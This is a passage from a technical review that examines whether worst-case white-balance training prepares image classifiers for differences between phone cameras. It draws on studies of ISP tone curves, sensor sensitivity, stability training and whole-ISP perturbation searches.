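Enlarging the print and zooming in raised accuracy with automatic exposure from 54% to 88%. The test used only twenty pictures, but they were the same in all four setups, and a 34-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of pictures. Lens, which was ahead by more than 20 points on the original photographs of these pictures, was slightly behind in all four new setups. The original photographs were taken with a different camera under different lights, so print size and framing may not explain the whole gap between them and the new ones.

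Framing could also affect comparisons between phones. Two phones at the same distance from a monitor may show the object at different sizes because their lenses differ. In Yuan and colleagues' test, zooming in on the small print raised accuracy by 7 points. Some of the instability between phones may therefore come from the object's size and sharpness rather than color.

Screens may at the same time hide some of the color differences between sensors. A screen makes every color by mixing light from red, green and blue elements. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the brightness of the three elements at some point. If there is no other light, the raw reading of camera $k$ is $\mathbf{I}_k = \mathbf{A}_k\mathbf{v}$, where the 3×3 matrix $\mathbf{A}_k$ depends on the spectra of the elements and the camera's color filters. For two cameras, this gives

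$$\mathbf{I}_2 = \mathbf{A}_2\,\mathbf{A}_1^{-1}\,\mathbf{I}_1.$$

Apart from noise and clipping, one matrix converts every color from the first sensor to the second, so a well-chosen color matrix in each ISP could completely cancel the difference between the sensors. Real objects reflect different mixtures of many wavelengths, so a matrix cannot do this for them. Two fabrics can produce the same values on one sensor and different values on another, and no matrix can restore a difference that the first sensor did not record. The phone studies may therefore underestimate how much sensors contribute to color differences outside the laboratory.

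## Whether worst-case white-balance training covers the differences between cameras

If training against the most harmful white balance also prepared a classifier for new cameras, its developer would need neither photographs from those cameras nor any knowledge of their ISPs. The case for this depends on four premises:

1. Color differences between cameras are mainly white-balance differences.
2. The simulated perturbation set contains the white-balance errors that real cameras make.
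3. A network that handles the most harmful rendering in the set also handles the other renderings and pictures close to them.
4. The training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by an acceptable amount.

No one appears to have tested the conclusion directly by training a network this way and comparing its predictions on photographs from several cameras. Each premise has some evidence behind it, but that evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

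### How much of the difference is white balance

The best support for white balance as the main difference between cameras comes from Kim and colleagues, who left out one ISP step at a time and found that omitting white balance did the most harm. But omitting the tone curve did almost as much harm, and real cameras apply both steps.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-ISP*, provide evidence on what differences between cameras remain after white balance. They photographed about 500 scenes with five phones triggered at the same moment, then trained a network to reproduce each phone's finished pictures. They gave the network images that already had the phone's chosen white balance and its own conversion to XYZ, a color space that does not depend on the camera. If white balance and the color matrix accounted for nearly all the differences, one function could turn these inputs into every phone's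 pictures. But existing networks gave unsatisfactory results when trained on mixed data from several phones, so Li and colleagues gave their network a separate list of learned numbers for each phone. Its root-mean-square error was about 9 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 12 for the best earlier design trained on the same phones. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the 3-level gap does not measure how much the phones differ after white balance.

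White balance cannot account for every difference between cameras. For example, two cameras with the same white balance and no color matrix will still produce different images if one raises linear values to the power 1/2.2 and the other to the power 1/1.8.

| Surface | Linear red, green, blue | Exponent 1/2.2 | Exponent 1/1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 |
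| Brown | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.48, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.41, 0.28 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The gray is neutral in both pictures but about 18 levels darker in the second. No color cast can turn one picture into the other, because a white-balance error that changes the gray also tints it. A shorter exposure could darken the gray from 0.48 to 0.41, but it would also darken white from 1 to 0.85. The brown becomes darker and more saturated, with a red value 1.9 times the blue in the first picture and 2.2 times in the second.

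The tone curve also changes the effect of a white-balance error. Tungsten gains in daylight multiply linear red by 0.625 and linear blue by 1.8, so a gray's blue value becomes 2.88 times its red value. After the two curves, this ratio is

$$2.88^{1/2.2} \approx 1.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.88^{1/1.8} \approx 1.80.$$

The same mistake therefore produces a stronger cast in the second camera. If the size of a cast is proportional to the error in mired, an error of 169 mired in the second camera produces the same cast as an error of about 207 mired in the first. A perturbation set built from the first camera's pictures would have to extend about 22% further to include that cast.

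Training on photographs from many cameras evidently does not make a network's answers stable from one camera to the next. In the phone study by Cidon and colleagues, a network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come from many cameras, still changed some of its answers when only the JPEG quality differed. This result counts against a weaker version of the premise, that white balance is the main unfamiliar difference between cameras even if it is not the main difference. The argument for that version is that a network trained on ImageNet has already seen many tone curves and color matrices, but few strong color casts.

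### What the simulated set leaves out

The white-balance emulator's perturbation set covers most of the errors that cameras make under ordinary lights. Its main gaps are green and magenta casts, which it cannot produce, and strong orange casts in daylight scenes. A developer could fill these gaps by re-rendering raw files with warmer settings and a range of tints. The second premise is therefore the easiest to repair, but the repair adds only more white-balance errors. Two correctly balanced cameras differ in other ways:

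| Source of the difference | What white-balance gains can do about it |
|---|---|
| Spectral sensitivity of the sensor | Match neutral objects, but not all other colors |
| Color matrix | Very little, because the matrix mixes channels |
| Tone curve | Nothing without tinting grays |
| Local tone mapping and highlight recovery | Nothing, because these vary across the picture |
| Noise, noise reduction and sharpening | Nothing |
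| Compression | Nothing |

Spectral sensitivity is the least obvious entry. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, write the raw value of a pixel as an integral over wavelength. For channel $c$, it is

$$x_c = \int \rho(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,L_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $\rho$ is the spectrum of the light, $R$ the share of each wavelength that the object reflects, and $L_c$ the sensor's sensitivity. White balance multiplies $x_c$ after the sensor has added up the wavelengths, so it cannot change how much each wavelength contributed. In their test suite for recognition from raw images, Cui and colleagues therefore treat a change of sensor as a separate kind of disturbance. They simulate it by translating a Nikon's raw images so that they resemble those of an iPhone X or a Galaxy S9. They leave out wrong white balance because it arises later, in the ISP.

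The emulator's two Adobe styles add a little variation in color rendering, so a search over all ten versions would sometimes pick the more harmful style as well as the more harmful temperature. But both styles come from the same converter, and the emulator cannot reproduce the effect of a phone that brightens the shadows in one corner but not equally dark pixels elsewhere.

### From the worst rendering to other pictures

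Within the perturbation set, the third premise holds almost by definition. If the highest loss over all renderings of a photograph is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the network gives the correct class more than half the probability in every rendering and so labels them all correctly. This applies to photographs on which training has brought the highest loss that low. For new photographs, one has to measure the highest loss.

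Pictures outside the set are harder. Let $x'$ be another camera's picture of the same scene, aligned with $x$ pixel by pixel. Then

$$L\big(f_w(x'),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta} L\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big) \;+\; \Lambda\,\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\big\|x'-T_\theta(x)\big\|,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the picture. The first term is what worst-case training reduces. The last factor is the distance from the other camera's picture to the closest rendering in the set, and in the tone-curve example it is large. Every middle gray is off by about 18 levels, more than twice the usual limit of 8 in pixel-norm training on CIFAR-10. Training on color casts can flatten the loss along the line from orange to blue and still leave it steep in the direction of a different tone curve.

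The color-filter experiment described earlier gives a reason for concern, since training against one kind of color change did little against more local ones.

Phan, Mannan and Heide show in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) that a classifier's weak points depend on the ISP that processes its input. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them with one camera, and sent the raw files through four ISPs: two chips used in cars and other machines, and two simple software pipelines. They classified all the results with the same ResNet-101, which had been fine-tuned on the ISPs' output because each ISP has its own white-balance coefficients and color matrix. They then added faint patterns to the raw files, chosen to make the network give a particular wrong answer.

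Phan and colleagues designed patterns to fool a network when its images were processed by a particular hardware chip. The patterns succeeded 93.5% or 94.4% of the time, depending on the chip, but caused mistakes with the other chip in only 28.4% and 34.3% of cases, even though they had not yet been designed to avoid such mistakes. When they were, success with the intended chip stayed at 92.2% and 93.8%, while mistakes fell below 5% with the other chip and to zero with the software pipelines. Phan and colleagues also tested two different lenses with the same image signal processor. Patterns aimed at one lens succeeded about 91% of the time and caused mistakes with the other in about 5% of cases.

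In another test, they attacked a network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 16 levels, and kept their changes to the picture on the monitor within that limit. The attack succeeded on up to 58.2% of pictures, compared with 26.6% in the network's original evaluation, because the ISP amplified the changes beyond the range covered by the network's training.

These patterns are deliberate attacks on individual pixels. They are not color casts, and no camera produces them by accident, so the success rates don't measure how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. They do show that a search run on one ISP's pictures can miss weaknesses that appear with another ISP. A search over color temperature could have the same problem, though searching only one or two parameters leaves far fewer possibilities to miss.

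### Training that helped across real phones

The most encouraging evidence for the third premise is that training on one kind of change sometimes helps with a very different kind. Cidon and colleagues tried this with MobileNetV2. They fine-tuned it on the Samsung phone's photographs, using a method called stability training, which adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,L_s(x,\tilde{x}).$$

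Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss on the photograph $x$, and $L_s$ measures how far the network's response to a second version $\tilde{x}$ differs from its response to $x$. One form of $L_s$ compares embeddings from just before the final layer, and the other uses relative entropy to compare the predicted probabilities. $\tilde{x}$ could be the same picture with random pixel noise, or with random changes in hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality. It could also be a real iPhone photograph, either of the same scene or from a small collection with ten pictures per class. The table gives the resulting instability between the Samsung and the iPhone.

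| Second version | Comparing embeddings | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Simulated phone differences | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| One of ten iPhone pictures per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| iPhone picture of the same scene | 3.91% | 6.32% |

Cidon and colleagues describe their best result as a reduction in instability of about 75%. That seems to be relative to the 14% to 17% they measured before fine-tuning, but that range came from five phones and the fine-tuning results came from two. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, instability fell by 46% with paired photographs, by 29% to 32% with simulated differences, and by 27% to 29% with pixel noise.

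Training with pixel noise helped almost as much as training with simulated changes in color and compression, even though pixel noise looks nothing like the difference between two phones. This supports the idea that training on one kind of perturbation can help with others. A likely explanation is that most unstable pictures lie close to a boundary between classes, so anything that smooths the network's response keeps some of them on one side. If so, white-balance training could help in the same way, but the benefit would not depend on white balance. A developer could get it from noise, which takes less computation than searching for the worst-case white balance.

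The differences between rows are also small in absolute terms. All ten percentages are multiples of roughly 0.3%, which would fit a test of about 332 pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning would then leave 24 or 22 unstable pictures, paired photographs 13 in the best case, and simulated changes 17 or 15. When the loss compared probabilities, simulated changes would beat pixel noise by one picture. The iPhone photographs did best only when the loss compared embeddings, and they came from the same iPhone as the test, so even the best result is weak evidence about a third phone.

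Kim and colleagues tested a remedy on all nine of their phones. During training, they multiplied each color channel by a random factor and raised the whole picture to a random power:

$$c' = r_c\,c, \quad r_c \sim U(1-d,\,1+d), \qquad\qquad I' = I^{\gamma}, \quad \gamma \sim U(1-d,\,1+d).$$

They call the first step random white balance, but it is a form of color jitter. The second step can reproduce the tone-curve example exactly, because raising the first camera's values to the power 2.2/1.8 ≈ 1.22 gives the second camera's values. One of their tests used $d = 0.3$, which lets $\gamma$ range from 0.7 to 1.3, and that range includes 1.22.

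They combined these changes with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights after every training batch and is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the data. The full method, HeteroSwitch, applies both techniques selectively. It alters a phone's pictures only if the shared network's loss on them is already lower than its recent average. The table shows the network's lowest accuracy on any phone, its average accuracy, and the variance of accuracy between phones.

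| Training | Worst phone | Average | Variance between phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard federated learning | 61.17% | 64.01% | 8.63 |
| Random channel gains and tone | 63.83% | 66.81% | 2.58 |
| The same, with weight averaging | 64.50% | 66.29% | 2.74 |
| HeteroSwitch | 64.71% | 67.38% | 1.77 |

The random changes produced most of the benefit, accounting for 2.66 of the 3.54 points gained on the worst phone and 88% of the fall in variance between phones. The standard deviation between phones fell from 2.9 points to 1.6 with random changes alone and to 1.3 with the full method. Weight averaging raised accuracy on the worst phone by 0.67 points but slightly lowered average accuracy.

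Kim and colleagues did not test across phones any models trained with random channel gains alone or random tone changes alone. The improvement could therefore come mostly from the tone changes, which white-balance training would not provide. They also chose the changes at random rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

HeteroSwitch's benefit depends heavily on the test. On CIFAR-100, with ten artificial "devices" that differed in contrast, brightness, saturation and hue, it raised accuracy by 24.4% in relative terms. On FLAIR, a collection of real users' photographs from more than a thousand types of device, average precision rose only from 47.72% to 47.80%, and variance fell by 6.3%. People with different phones also photograph different things, so color may explain only a small part of the variation in FLAIR. Still, the gap between the two results is a reason not to rely on simulated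 tests.

### The loss on ordinary photographs

Mild random changes do not always lower accuracy. They raised the average in the nine-phone test by 2.8 points, and stability training slightly improved accuracy in the two-phone test. However, the effect of a method on average accuracy can depend on the network. With ShuffleNet, a different small network, HeteroSwitch reduced the variance between phones from 10.92 to 4.24 but lowered average accuracy from 67.09% to 64.76%.

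None of these results involves worst-case training, which is likely to reduce accuracy more. The closest available comparison is color-filter training, which lowered accuracy on original CIFAR-10 pictures by 8.4 points, though a search over a modest range of color temperatures should lower it much less. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a narrow range of color temperatures and doubtful for a wide one.

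The acceptable loss of accuracy also depends on the user. A company whose app runs on a thousand phone models may accept slightly lower average accuracy for more consistent answers, but the owner of a single inspection camera gains nothing from that trade. Kim and colleagues argue that applying the same augmentation to every phone can hurt the less common ones, so they switch it off for pictures the network has not yet learned.

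### Widening the set to the whole ISP

If varying white balance alone is too narrow, an alternative is to vary every step of the ISP. Let $r$ be a raw image and $\Phi(r;\theta)$ the finished picture, where $\theta$ now includes the black level, white balance, color matrix, sharpening, noise reduction and tone curve. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) built such an ISP in software so that gradients can pass from the classifier's loss back to the ISP's parameters. They call a test picture "physically faithful" if it is the output of the ISP for some raw image. A finished picture with blur or noise added to it may not meet this definition.

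They collected raw microscope images of white blood cells and raw drone images of cars, then processed them in twelve ways, combining three methods for filling in missing colors, two for sharpening and two for noise reduction. For each task, they trained a model on each version and tested it on all twelve. Average accuracy on the cells was 82% when the test images were processed in the same way as the training images and 80% across the test versions, though one combination was much harder than the rest. For the cars, intersection over union fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Medium-strength artificial corruptions of the finished pictures lowered these scores much further, to 55% and 0.49. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of test. For the cells, none of the three best training versions on the processing test was among the three best on the corruption test.

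The twelve versions all had the same white balance, color matrix and tone curve, so the small losses are not evidence that color rendering is harmless. Oala and colleagues varied the other steps in a separate experiment, a search for the most harmful ISP settings:

$$\max_{\tilde\theta}\;\; L\big(f_w(\Phi(r;\tilde\theta)),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|\Phi(r;\tilde\theta)-\Phi(r;\theta)\big\|^2.$$

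The second term penalizes large changes to the picture, so a smaller $\lambda$ lets the search make larger changes. The search finds one setting for the whole collection of images. Changing all the steps together did the most damage. Among single steps, black level and noise reduction were the most harmful for cell classification. The size of the change in the picture did not reliably predict the harm. In one comparison, blurring altered the pictures almost twice as much as a wrong black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. For this classifier, a search over white balance alone would have missed the most harmful settings.

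A whole-ISP set would cover tone curves, color matrices, noise reduction and, with an added step, compression. But Oala and colleagues state that their model leaves out the sensor and the optics, so differences in spectral sensitivity and lens sharpness would have to be handled separately.

It would also cost much more to search. With seven parameters and nine values for each, a full grid has $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, renderings per photograph, compared with nine for color temperature alone. Drawing ten random settings and keeping the worst would still be affordable, but it would find much less. Suppose that the network fails when each of the seven parameters is in the harmful half of its range. That region is 1/128 of the set, and the chance that at least one of ten draws lands in it is

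$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{128}\right)^{10} \approx 0.075.$$

Gradients make the search practical, but commercial ISPs do not provide them. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate their two hardware chips and found that an imitation could produce images that looked right and still give misleading gradients. They had to retrain it on images altered by the attack before the attack worked reliably. Steps that act before or during color processing also require raw images, which are scarce. Cui and colleagues count 4,259 images in one labeled raw collection and 2,230 in another, compared with more than a million in ImageNet.

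A wide set can also include pictures that no camera would produce. If the tone curve has no limits, the most harmful rendering is often an almost black picture, from which the network learns nothing. Less extreme cases are harder to exclude. A camera maker chooses the color matrix, tone curve and saturation to work together, but a search that treats them as independent can combine the steepest curve with the strongest saturation. Training on such pictures could use up the network's capacity and lower its accuracy on real ones, but unrealistic pictures don't always harm training. When Oala and colleagues trained the ISP together with the cell classifier, the ISP produced pictures with visible artifacts, yet the classifier learned faster and more steadily than with a fixed ISP. Unrealistic pictures are a more serious problem in a test, where they can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

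Recent work on recognition uses milder versions of this idea. Cui and colleagues alter raw training images with random brightness, noise, blur and channel gains. The red and blue gains lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the three gains add up to 3. The strongest blue cast, with red, green and blue gains of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, corresponds to roughly 30 mired in the earlier daylight example. The strongest green cast, with gains of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, is larger, so this augmentation includes the casts that the emulator lacks. Cui and colleagues report better object detection and segmentation, including under disturbances absent from training, but they attribute the improvement to the augmentation as a whole, so the contribution of the channel gains is unknown.

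*POS-ISP* (Won, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the ISP to an existing recognition network by choosing which processing steps to use, in what order and with what parameters. To steer the search away from useless images, it penalizes any whose average brightness is below 0.01 or above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method suits a robot or car maker who controls the camera, but it does not help a service that receives finished photographs from other people's phones.

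A set based on actual phones would avoid most impossible combinations. The network by Li and colleagues can take a finished picture from one phone, estimate the image before rendering, and render it again in the style of any of the other four. It can also blend two phones' styles. A search over these styles would be small and close to real cameras, but Li and colleagues did not use it to train classifiers. The network may also be too inaccurate. Even when it starts from the true image before rendering, its error is about 9 levels, half the difference between the two grays in the tone-curve example.
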